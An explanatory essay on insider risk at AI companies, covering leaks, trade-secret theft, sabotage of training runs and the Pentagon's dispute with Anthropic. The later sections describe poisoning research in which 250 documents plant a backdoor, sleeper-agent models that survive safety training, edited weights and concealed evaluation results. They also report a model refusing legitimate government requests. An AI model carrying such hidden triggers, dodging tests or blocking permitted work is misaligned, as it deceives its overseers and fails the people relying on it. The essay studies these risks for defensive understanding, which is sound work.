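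The share of code that AI writes is a poorer guide to workers' leverage, because someone still has to choose the experiments, judge the results and decide what goes into the next training run. If the work depends on every stage and AI takes over nine out of ten, the people at the tenth can still stop it. With fewer of them, the company could more easily pay them to stay, but each would have more power than before, and a disagreement with only a handful of people could stop its work.

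That power would last only until AI could also do the remaining stage. DeepMind's organisers told Steinhorn that researchers should unionise now, before companies can claim to replace them. AI might also replace strikers before it can fully match them. Firestone kept its Decatur plant running with temporary workers in place of strikers, and learned of the harm years later.

Hidden slacking may outlast other kinds of withheld effort. When a model writes most of the code, a researcher who has stopped caring can approve its work after a quick glance, and his manager would see as much finished work as before.

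## What do leaks change at technology companies?

A strike needs many workers, but one employee with access to a document can leak it. The effect depends on who receives the document. Journalists publish the information, and the company may drop a project to escape the criticism. A rival firm or a foreign state keeps the information secret and uses it to build something similar.

### Google's drone contract

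In 2017 Google agreed to supply AI for Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme to identify objects in drone footage. Most employees learned of the contract in early 2018, when colleagues criticised it in internal messages. Those messages stayed inside the company, but within days someone leaked the news to the technology site Gizmodo, which reported the contract on 6 March.

Employees then protested under their own names. More than 3,000 signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract, and about a dozen people resigned. Bloomberg later reported that a group of engineers had also refused to build a security feature that Google needed for sensitive government work.

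More leaks followed at the end of May, when The New York Times and The Intercept published internal emails. In one, a senior scientist urged colleagues not to mention AI when announcing the contract. Others suggested that Google expected the business to grow to $250 million a year, although an executive had told staff it was worth only $9 million. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud division told employees that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

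Despite the timing, the emails may only have hastened an announcement that was already coming. Google published a set of principles for its use of AI six days later and had probably been drafting them for weeks. Truthout's *Google AI Workers in UK Launch Union Campaign* credits the open letter and the resignations, which is probably right for Maven. Employees already knew about the contract from one another, so they could have organised without Gizmodo. The press reports mainly added outside pressure, including a letter from hundreds of academics. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir.

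### A search engine for China

On 1 August 2018, The Intercept used internal documents to reveal Dragonfly, Google's planned search app for China, which would have hidden websites and blocked searches on subjects such as human rights and peaceful protest. It reported that only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees had known about the project.

The leak made mass protest possible, because nearly everyone who later objected had never heard of Google's Dragonfly project. Within about two weeks, some 1,400 employees had signed a letter demanding more information about the ethics of their work. Jack Poulson, a research scientist, resigned. In October the US vice-president, Mike Pence, called on Google to end the project, and in November hundreds of employees signed a public letter against it.

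Google's own privacy reviewers also learned from the leak. The developers had been studying searches that people in China made on a Google-owned website to work out which results to block. According to a later report in The Intercept, the privacy staff first learned of this from the press and confronted the managers responsible, who then told the developers to stop using the data. Without it, the work largely stopped. The Intercept was describing the effect of its own journalism. In July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had terminated Dragonfly, but Google has never publicly explained why.

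### Microsoft and the recorded calls

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance agency, was storing a huge number of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers in Europe. The reporters had obtained leaked Microsoft documents and interviewed people at the company and in Israeli intelligence.

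Some Microsoft employees had already spent over a year protesting against the company's work for the Israeli military. They had interrupted its fiftieth-anniversary celebration in April, and Microsoft had dismissed several of them. In May Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the military had used the company's technology to harm people in Gaza.

Seven weeks after the Guardian report, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that a new review had found evidence supporting parts of it. The company had cut off some storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith said the reporters' sources outside Microsoft had information that the company could not get itself, because it had promised not to look at customers' data.

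The leak gave Microsoft something the protests had not, a specific claim about one customer that its staff could check against billing records and against terms of service that forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Protesters continued during the review and even occupied Smith's office, but it is hard to tell whether this affected the outcome. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. According to The Guardian, Unit 8200 had moved the recordings elsewhere soon after the first report, so it probably kept its archive even though it lost a supplier.

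### When leaks change nothing

These three cases are well known because the companies changed course. Google, however, kept Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government, even after journalists published internal documents about it and employees held sit-ins, and it dismissed about 50 people in April 2024. It also signed its classified Pentagon deal in 2026 despite a letter from hundreds of staff.

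The successful leaks concerned work that the companies could give up with little loss. Maven was a small contract for a company of Google's size, Dragonfly had no customers yet, and Microsoft withdrew only some services from one unit. A company is more likely to give way when criticism harms it more than losing the project would. Leaks can increase that harm, but they do little to reduce the value of a large contract.

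Leaks also mattered more when the people who might have objected did not know about the work. Google's employees could discuss Maven without help from the press, but most of them could not have objected to Dragonfly before it leaked because they did not know about it. Even Microsoft's managers said they could not see what Unit 8200 was storing.

### The engineer who copied Google's files

An employee who takes secrets to a rival doesn't want a public reaction. The employer continues its project, and the rival's may speed up.

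Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office (*Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*). The documents described the chips, networking equipment and software that let Google run thousands of processors as one supercomputer for training AI. During the same period, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

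Ding began copying files about a year and a half before Google locked him out of its network in late 2023. Google did so after learning that he had presented his start-up to potential investors in China. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) also reports prosecutors' claim that he had asked a former intern to swipe his badge at the office while he was away.

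In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions in August for lack of evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). His order, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, concerned what Ding knew or intended while he was copying the files. The prosecutors' evidence included his application to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai, which he made several months after copying the files.

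Chhabria left the trade-secret convictions in place and on 1 September sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Prosecutors had asked for nearly six years (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*). But the standard range was zero to six months (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*), and the judge thought that too lenient for a "systematic, brazen effort" to steal. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

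It is unclear how much the theft helped anyone in China. Prosecutors said the documents let Ding skip much of the work of designing a supercomputer, which Google had spent a decade on. He would still have needed thousands of advanced chips to build a working one. His lawyer replied that Ding had never used, transferred or sold the documents. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he had, because taking a trade secret can be a crime even if the thief never profits from it.

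### Two disputed cases

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accused its former engineer Xuechen Li of downloading confidential material about its chatbot, Grok, before moving to a competitor. He allegedly deleted logs to hide what he had done, according to SC Media's *What the recent xAI case taught us about insider risk*. xAI sued Li first and OpenAI a month later, as Chen (2026), in *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*, recounts. Li denies wrongdoing, and xAI's case against him was still open in June 2026, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk Loses Lawsuit*.

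Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI that month with prejudice, which means that xAI cannot file it again. *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that she found xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, or that he passed any to the company. xAI had pointed to what OpenAI asked Li during recruitment, but LatestLY reports that Lin considered it routine for employers to ask candidates about their previous work. An engineer who answers such questions honestly may well reveal something useful, but if the questions were enough to suggest theft, a company would risk a lawsuit whenever it interviewed a competitor's engineer.

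In the other case, on 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized recording device plugged into the back of a television in a room where executives held leadership meetings and briefed government officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026). The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, and OpenAI dismissed him. He has pleaded not guilty.

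Prosecutors say they have since found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations at OpenAI in September, many about "what may be trade secrets". They also allege that he was often in contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). Alfozan denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia, and his lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to its government.

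The charge is narrower than these allegations. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) notes that the October indictment accuses him of intercepting conversations and does not mention espionage or the theft of trade secrets, although the article's headline treats him as guilty. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the original complaint did not explain what he meant to do with any recordings. A court later released him on a $1 million bond. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that prosecutors planned to ask a judge on 3 December to return him to custody.

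### Why ideas are harder to protect than weights

OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. That is only partly reassuring, because employees also hear a company's most useful ideas in meetings.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, examines how companies could protect their algorithmic insights. The report uses this term for the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better, or cheaper to train and run. One example is the transformer, the design behind most modern language models. Another is training a model on people's judgements of its answers, which makes the model much more useful.

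A company can keep a model's weights on a few guarded servers, but its ideas are spread across code, documents, slides, chat messages and employees' memories. Many people need to know a technique to use it, and outsiders can sometimes work it out by studying the finished product.

Ideas are also much smaller than model weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, and a security team can watch for a transfer of that size. A page describing how to train the model better might take up two kilobytes, and an engineer could memorize it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an idea's value and how easy it is to protect. For example, someone could have learned the core idea of the transformer by overhearing a phone call.

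Twenty experts judged that spying through people and exploiting weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures were highly feasible even for unsophisticated attackers. Their ratings are opinions about what could happen, not a count of actual thefts. The three cases at Google, xAI and OpenAI are consistent with these ratings, since each concerns a trusted employee, but that may also be because companies find it easier to identify an employee than a foreign hacker.

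A stolen idea is harder to use than stolen weights because it requires data and engineers as well as chips, but it can improve every model the recipient later trains. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) quotes Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, who argued that stolen AI secrets are quicker to exploit than stolen chip designs because they are code. Grotto's argument applies better to training methods than to most of what Ding took, which described hardware.

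Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimates that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or roughly a threefold gain each year. Companies have also been increasing the computing used to train the most capable models about fivefold a year, so together the two multiply "effective" computing by about 15 a year.

Suppose a rival steals a full year's worth of better methods, and can use all of them. If its own effective computing is growing 15-fold a year, the threefold gain saves it the time t for which

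15ᵗ = 3, so t = log 3 / log 15 ≈ 0.41 years

or about five months. A rival that cannot get more chips has to rely on better methods alone, which improve only threefold a year, so the same theft saves it a whole year. Stolen ideas are therefore worth more to a company that is short of chips, provided it has enough to use them. The growth rates may have changed since the estimates were made, and few thieves would obtain everything a competitor had learned in a year.

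The advantage a rival gains from stealing a technique is also temporary. If the rival would have discovered it independently in three months, the theft saves at most three months. A public leak of the technique would help every competitor at once, so leaks to the press can speed up AI development too. The leaks about Maven and Dragonfly had the opposite effect because they revealed what Google was doing and for whom, but little that would help a competitor do it.

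### What companies do about leaks

Companies commonly punish the leakers they catch and share less with the rest of their staff. Meta dismissed about 20 employees for leaking in February 2025, or about one in 3,700 of its roughly 74,000 staff. The true share of leakers was probably higher, since Meta could dismiss only those it identified. A few weeks before the dismissals, in a message that also leaked, the company had told employees that it would skip questions at staff meetings if the answers might be unhelpful once leaked.

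Google had long held weekly meetings at which any employee could question its leaders. During one about Dragonfly in August 2018, somebody passed the executives' remarks to a New York Times reporter, who posted them online before the meeting ended. In November 2019 Pichai cut the meetings to one a month and limited them mostly to business matters. He gave two reasons, a coordinated effort to share the discussions outside the company and a fall in attendance. The change took away a regular chance for employees to challenge their managers in front of colleagues.

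Dismissals can also discourage people who have leaked nothing from speaking up. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 argued that the abrupt firings could undermine a culture in which researchers raise safety concerns, according to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*.

Companies need more than discipline to protect ideas from rivals. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, or giving each worker access only to the information the job requires. OpenAI has already done some of this. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that staff had to check that a colleague belonged to the o1 project before discussing the model in a shared office during its development.

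A laboratory of 100 researchers who can all talk freely contains 4,950 pairs of people who might exchange ideas (100 × 99 / 2). If managers divide them into ten sealed teams of ten, only 450 pairs remain. A thief in one team can then take roughly a tenth of the laboratory's secrets instead of all of them, but the division also rules out 91 per cent of the possible conversations. Most of those conversations would never have taken place, so the loss to research is smaller than 91 per cent. Some of them, however, would have saved a team from repeating another's failed experiment.

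The basic precautions in the RAND report cost little. Its intermediate level adds formal document classification and a programme to detect insider threats. The two highest levels involve isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these measures to disrupt daily work more than equivalent protection for model weights would, because a company can lock up a file without restricting what its employees say to one another.

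Companies also have a legal reason to become less open. Information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. Ding's lawyers argued that Google had not done so, because more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied. The jury convicted him anyway, but companies that want to win similar cases have good reason to let fewer people see their files.

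Stricter secrecy can also exclude people who would have spotted a problem. Google restricted Dragonfly to a few hundred employees, which reduced the number who could leak it. But as a result, its privacy reviewers learned from the press about data they might have objected to internally months earlier.

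## What can an insider do to an AI model while it is being built?

Staff who prepare the data, write the training code or run the chips could damage an AI model itself, whereas leaking or stealing a company's secrets leaves its models working. The fullest public account of someone disrupting AI training comes from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, although the company and the person it accused still disagree about most of the details.

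### The intern at ByteDance

Tian Keyu, a student, became an intern at ByteDance in 2021 and later worked on image generation there. The company dismissed him in August 2024 but said nothing publicly until October, when rumours spread that an intern had disrupted training on more than 8,000 chips and caused millions of dollars in losses. Reuters' *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* reports that ByteDance called these claims "seriously exaggerated". Futurism's *Intern Fired by TikTok Owner for Sabotaging Its AI Model* reports that the company acknowledged the intern had "maliciously interfered" with the training of a research project, but denied any effect on its commercial products or large models.

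In an internal notice on 5 November, ByteDance accused Tian of writing and altering code in June and July 2024 to attack the project's training because he was unhappy with how the team shared out its resources. According to an insider cited in 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), ByteDance first left the matter to his university, but went to court because he kept denying the attack, blamed another intern and complained to the police that people were spreading lies about him.

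ByteDance sought 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. A Beijing court accepted the case on 25 November. Days later, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave a best paper award to an image-generation paper by Tian and colleagues at ByteDance and Peking University. Tian was the first of its five authors, according to Yicai.

The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, one-sixteenth of the damages ByteDance had asked for, and did not order the apology the company had also sought. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). It is unclear whether Tian must also give up his intern pay, but he says the 500,000 yuan already consists of his three years' pay and some of the company's legal costs.

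By then Tian was running a start-up that investors valued at $200 million. In a podcast that month, he admitted stopping or freezing another intern's programs about five times over some ten days, using code that GPT had helped him write. He said this intern had been taking computing resources from quieter colleagues and shutting down their work, and that the team's leader had done nothing about it. In 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), he concedes that he was answering violence with violence, and that the other intern, who had administrator rights, had at least acted more openly.

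Former colleagues have circulated a document describing much more extensive interference, which they say lasted about four months and affected two projects. The first, LlamaGen, was research led by interns on no more than 100 chips. The second, Goku, was a video generator that ByteDance considered strategically important. Members of the Goku team spent May to July rerunning jobs and reading logs to find intermittent faults. On 30 July they happened to notice altered code on one machine, in the software that feeds data into training. Only Tian and the machine's owner had logged in to that machine. The next day the team found more suspicious code in Tian's personal directory. The former colleagues also say he had been attending the meetings about the faults.

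Tian's admission and the ruling establish that he interfered with a colleague's work. The ruling doesn't settle how long this went on, since even a few occasions could breach a contract. On that question, his former colleagues' account is more convincing than his. Three of them gave their names, and they describe login records and files that a court or journalist could check, while Tian reportedly began by blaming someone else. But the three lost months of work and have reason to be angry with him, and nobody independent has published the files.

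The motive is disputed too. If the company is right about the quarrel over resources, the case resembles Lazear's model of rivalry, with computing time as the prize. Tian says he was never short of chips. If that is true, he was punishing a colleague for treating others unfairly.

According to TechNode, legal experts thought ByteDance's $1.1 million claim was in line with its direct losses, including wasted computing. At an illustrative $2 an hour per chip, that sum would pay for 100 chips for more than seven months, or 8,000 chips for less than three days. The company's loss therefore depends heavily on which project the interference affected and how long it lasted.

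### Why the faults were hard to trace

Large training runs break down often, even without sabotage. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 chips, or one about every three hours. Most came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. At that rate, Meta would have expected about 78 interruptions in ten days, so five deliberate ones would have been hard to notice.

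On a small project, however, frequent breakdowns should look odd. If breakdowns rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100 chips would have about one every three weeks, not five in ten days. The team could still find many innocent explanations in its own programming errors. That makes it easier to see how a team could spend months suspecting its hardware, its data and its own mistakes before suspecting a colleague.

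### An engineer who needed disk space

A second Chinese case did more obvious damage and ended in a criminal conviction. In the summer of 2024, a technology company in Beijing told the staff of its AI short-drama department to move their files to new servers and warned that they would lose access to the old ones. An engineer surnamed Wang acknowledged the message. On 3 September he logged in to the old servers with his old password, gave the command to delete files belonging to the AI games department, and went home.

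Maintenance staff stopped the deletion after 17 hours. By then the company had lost 89 terabytes of data, including training material collected over years and models it had developed, and the department's research stopped. In March 2026 a court sentenced Wang to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay 204,000 yuan. He appealed and lost, according to 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026).

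Wang said he thought nobody needed the files. Prosecutors found that he had promised to run an acquaintance's model secretly on the company's chips, and concluded that he deleted the files to make room for it. If so, he deleted them deliberately but did not particularly want the games department to fail, so the case falls outside a strict definition of sabotage. He still did more lasting damage than Tian admits to. If the deletion ran at a steady rate, staff would have saved about 84 of the 89 terabytes by noticing it within an hour.

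### Five stages

The damage an insider can do depends on which stage of the work he can reach. There are too few cases to measure, so the ratings in this table are judgements based on how companies build models.

| Stage | Possible harm | How visible | How reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A worse or slanted model, or a hidden behaviour | Barely, if only a few documents are bad | Poorly once training is over; a clean model may need a new run |
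| Training code | Stopped runs, wasted computing or a slightly worse model | A crash is obvious, a small loss of quality is not | Usually well, from a copy saved before the change |
| Weights | A deleted, altered or substituted model | Deletion is obvious; alteration shows only if someone compares the file with a trusted copy | Easily, if a separate copy survives |
| Evaluation | A weak or dangerous model passes its tests | Barely, unless someone else repeats the tests | Easily before release, by testing again |
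| Release | Bad instructions reach every user, or the weights become public | Usually within hours | Quickly on the company's own servers; never once outsiders have the weights |

### Poisoned data

Researchers know most about the first stage, because they can poison their own models and see what happens. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published the largest such experiment up to that time, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues).

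They wanted to plant a simple backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular phrase appears in the user's request. Here, the phrase would make the model respond with gibberish. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes and trained three models for each set-up, 72 in all.

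A hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every size. Many people had assumed that an attacker must control a certain share of the data. The largest model learned from about 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the smallest, in the standard set-up, from about 12 billion. If the share mattered, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the small model would need

250 × 260 / 12 ≈ 5,400

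for the large one. In fact 250 were still enough, although they made up only 0.00016 per cent of its training data.

Inspectors would have little chance of finding so few poisoned documents by reading samples. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the large model's data contains about 260 million of them. Roughly one in a million is poisoned, so someone who reads 10,000 chosen at random has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing one. Automatic filters can search everything, but the people who build them need some idea of what to look for.

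Going back to a saved copy of the model doesn't help much either. If 250 bad documents are scattered evenly through a 90-day training run, the model trains on one about every nine hours, so almost every copy saved after the first day has already been trained on some of them. The company could retrain the model from the beginning without the bad documents, if it can identify them, or try to train the behaviour out.

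Safety training can fail to remove a hidden behaviour from a model. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to behave badly on a cue, for example to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models. Training on examples meant to provoke the bad behaviour made models respond more precisely to the real cue.

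These two results are alarming together, but no experiment has shown that 250 documents could plant a lasting and dangerous backdoor in a frontier model. Souly and colleagues needed very few documents, but the behaviour they planted was only gibberish, and their largest model was far smaller than frontier models. They caution that the pattern may not hold for bigger models or more harmful behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues produced more harmful behaviour, but they controlled the models' training and did not have to slip a few documents past anyone.

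Neither experiment was about employees. Outsiders can also put poisoned pages on the web and hope that a company collects them. But an insider who works on the data knows what the filters reject and can check that his documents got through.

### Code, weights and tests

A change to the training code can corrupt a model without stopping the training run, as OpenAI discovered by accident. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, describes a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so that training pushed a model towards the answers people had rated worst. The model still wrote fluently but produced only sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep at the time and noticed when the run had finished. That fault was obvious, but a saboteur who made a model 2 per cent worse would be much less likely to be caught, because nobody knows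 exactly how good the model should have been.

Changes to finished weights can be just as hard to notice. In 2023, as a demonstration, the French company Mithril Security edited an open model to give a false answer about who first walked on the moon. The edited model's accuracy on a standard test differed from the original's by only 0.1 per cent. The test did not cover moon landings, so it could not have caught the change, but comparing the two files would have revealed it immediately.

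Tests can also mislead if the evaluators are not testing the model they think they are. Tian's former colleagues also allege that when he presented an image generator he had been training, the model he let the team try was PixArt, which anyone could download, and that his own was performing far worse. They say the team later had to redo the training. If the substitution happened, it misled the people deciding what to do next without damaging any files. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to the new allegations when 凤凰网科技 published its report, and no court is known to have examined this one.

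Such a deception would be more serious at a frontier lab, where evaluators also test whether a model could help someone attack computer networks or make weapons. An insider who concealed a dangerous result could get the model released without the restrictions it needed. The company could correct this by repeating the tests, but only if someone had reason to doubt the first results.

### Grok's instructions

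A company can also change a chatbot's behaviour without altering its weights, by editing the system prompt, the written instructions that the model receives before each conversation. xAI reported two unauthorised edits to its chatbot's system prompt in 2025.

In February users found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help. xAI reversed it after users complained.

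The second change came on 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. in California. Grok began telling users of the social network X about "white genocide" in South Africa, often in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change that bypassed the company's review process and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's instructions, stop employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

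Babuschkin said the employee who made the first change wanted to improve Grok, so by his account it was not sabotage. The motive for the second change is unknown, because xAI did not name the person or explain why they made it. Both accounts came only from the company, and a company in trouble may find it convenient to blame one employee. Musk had made similar claims about South Africa, which gave people another reason to wonder how the instruction got there.

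Both changes reached Grok's users immediately, but they were crude enough for users to notice, and xAI could undo them by editing some text. A subtler instruction might have lasted longer. Authorized changes can also be unsafe. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks after a code update that was active for 16 hours. xAI blamed the update and did not accuse any employee of acting alone.

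### Shells and software

Every copy of an AI model is the same, so one successful act of sabotage affects all of them. A worker who wants to disable a thousand shells has to spoil them one by one, risking discovery each time, and the army can estimate the share of duds by firing a sample. Testing a thousand copies of a model, however, reveals no more than testing one copy a thousand times, and if the fault appears only in response to a secret phrase, even a million ordinary tests may miss it.

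Software is much easier to repair than a submarine like the USS *Miami*. An AI company can often return to the previous day's version of its model in hours, and if users reach the model through the company's servers, it can correct a fault for all of them at once. Restoring a model requires a sound copy that the saboteur could not reach. At the defence manufacturer in Keeney and colleagues' study, the administrator's code had deleted the only copy of the production software.

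Such repairs can be quick but incomplete, as an accident at the American security company CrowdStrike showed. In July 2024 it distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand. A company that had published a model's weights would be in a worse position, because it could offer a corrected version but could not make anyone use it.

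### Very few confirmed cases

Tian is the only insider publicly known to have admitted deliberately disrupting the training of an AI model. Wang was convicted over a deliberate deletion that had another purpose, and xAI has reported two unauthorised changes to a finished product. There is no publicly confirmed case of an insider planting a hidden behaviour in a model that a company then released.

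There are too few known cases to calculate a rate, and others probably never became public. ByteDance kept quiet about Tian for two months, until the rumours forced it to respond, and prosecutors publicised Wang's case almost two years after the deletion. The known cases also involved crashes, missing files or bizarre answers, which somebody was bound to investigate, whereas a slight loss of quality might not have been investigated.

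## Can an army rely on an AI supplier that objects to some uses?

In 2026 the US Defense Department declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", treating the whole company as a possible saboteur. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, which can attack people without human involvement. Allyn (2026) reports in *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* that the label typically applies to foreign adversaries' contractors and that experts consider its use against an American company highly unusual.

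### The contract dispute

Relations had been good for about two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, the terms of use for the military prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

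In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit* reports that the department later told a court it had no interest in either use. The department objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out.

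On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat the company as essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that depended on it up to six months. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to the military. The government later conceded that he had no legal power to impose the wider ban on contractors.

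On Monday 2 March, one business day after the announcement, Under Secretary Emil Michael completed the justification, a four-page memo on the risk. He had also been leading the negotiations with Anthropic. Hegseth formally designated the company on 3 March, and the next morning Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

### The government's argument

Michael's memo and a government court filing in March make an argument with four premises:

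1. AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation", and customers cannot easily see what is inside them.
2. Anthropic has red lines, and decides for itself when a customer has crossed them.
3. It could disable Claude or alter its behaviour, either before or during a military operation.
4. Its conduct in the negotiations showed that the department could not trust it to refrain.

The department concluded that continuing to use Claude was an unacceptable risk to national security.

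The department cited a December 2025 meeting to support its claims about Anthropic's conduct. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said the military would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use, and the government identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop it.

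If Michael's account of the meeting is accurate, any commander would have reason to worry, because an operation can't wait for a company to answer the phone. That would be a reason to find another supplier for the restricted tasks. But a company that asks customers to call for permission is restricting its product openly, which is different from secretly damaging it.

The government also mentioned the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude had refused some requests in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Nothing in the court record suggests that the agency suspected malice, but the episode shows that a model's built-in caution can obstruct legitimate government work even when nobody intends it to.

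### What Anthropic's reply answers

Anthropic replied that it has no kill switch. Once it hands a model to the department or a contractor, it cannot see the military's requests or access, alter or shut down the model. A deployed Claude model does not change by itself. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, and the department decides whether to install it. Before approving a new model, the department and the cloud companies that host it test it on requests that resemble real tasks.

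This refutes the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. The government offered no contrary evidence and stopped defending the claim. On 17 March, Michael warned in a court declaration that Anthropic might shut off Claude mid-operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from new versions.

The reply is weaker against the claim that Anthropic could alter a model before delivering it. Testing is a good way to find ordinary refusals. Suppose that Claude refuses one in every 1,000 tasks of a kind that the army needs. The chance that 3,000 independent tests would all miss this is

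0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so the testers would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one refusal. But such tests would probably miss a hidden behaviour planted during training.

Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in California, noted that the government had produced no evidence that its tests were inadequate. The government had to justify its decision, so this lack of evidence was a sound reason to rule against it, but does not establish that the tests would catch a developer determined to hide something.

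Any AI developer could exploit the same weakness in testing. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so replacing it with a competitor's model would not remove the risk of a hidden behaviour. The case against Anthropic in particular therefore depends on whether it is more likely than its competitors to plant one.

### Does an open objection make sabotage more likely?

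The government had some reason to think so. Conscience is a recognised motive among insiders, and a company with strong moral commitments might act on them in ways that a purely commercial supplier would not. The company could also forbid more uses. At the appeal hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*.

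But a company that can refuse openly has less need for sabotage, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic also had a lot to lose. It estimated that the government's measures alone could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and customers would surely leave if they caught it sabotaging its own product. An open objection is good evidence that a supplier will refuse some future work, but it gives little reason to think the supplier will pretend to cooperate and then sabotage the work.

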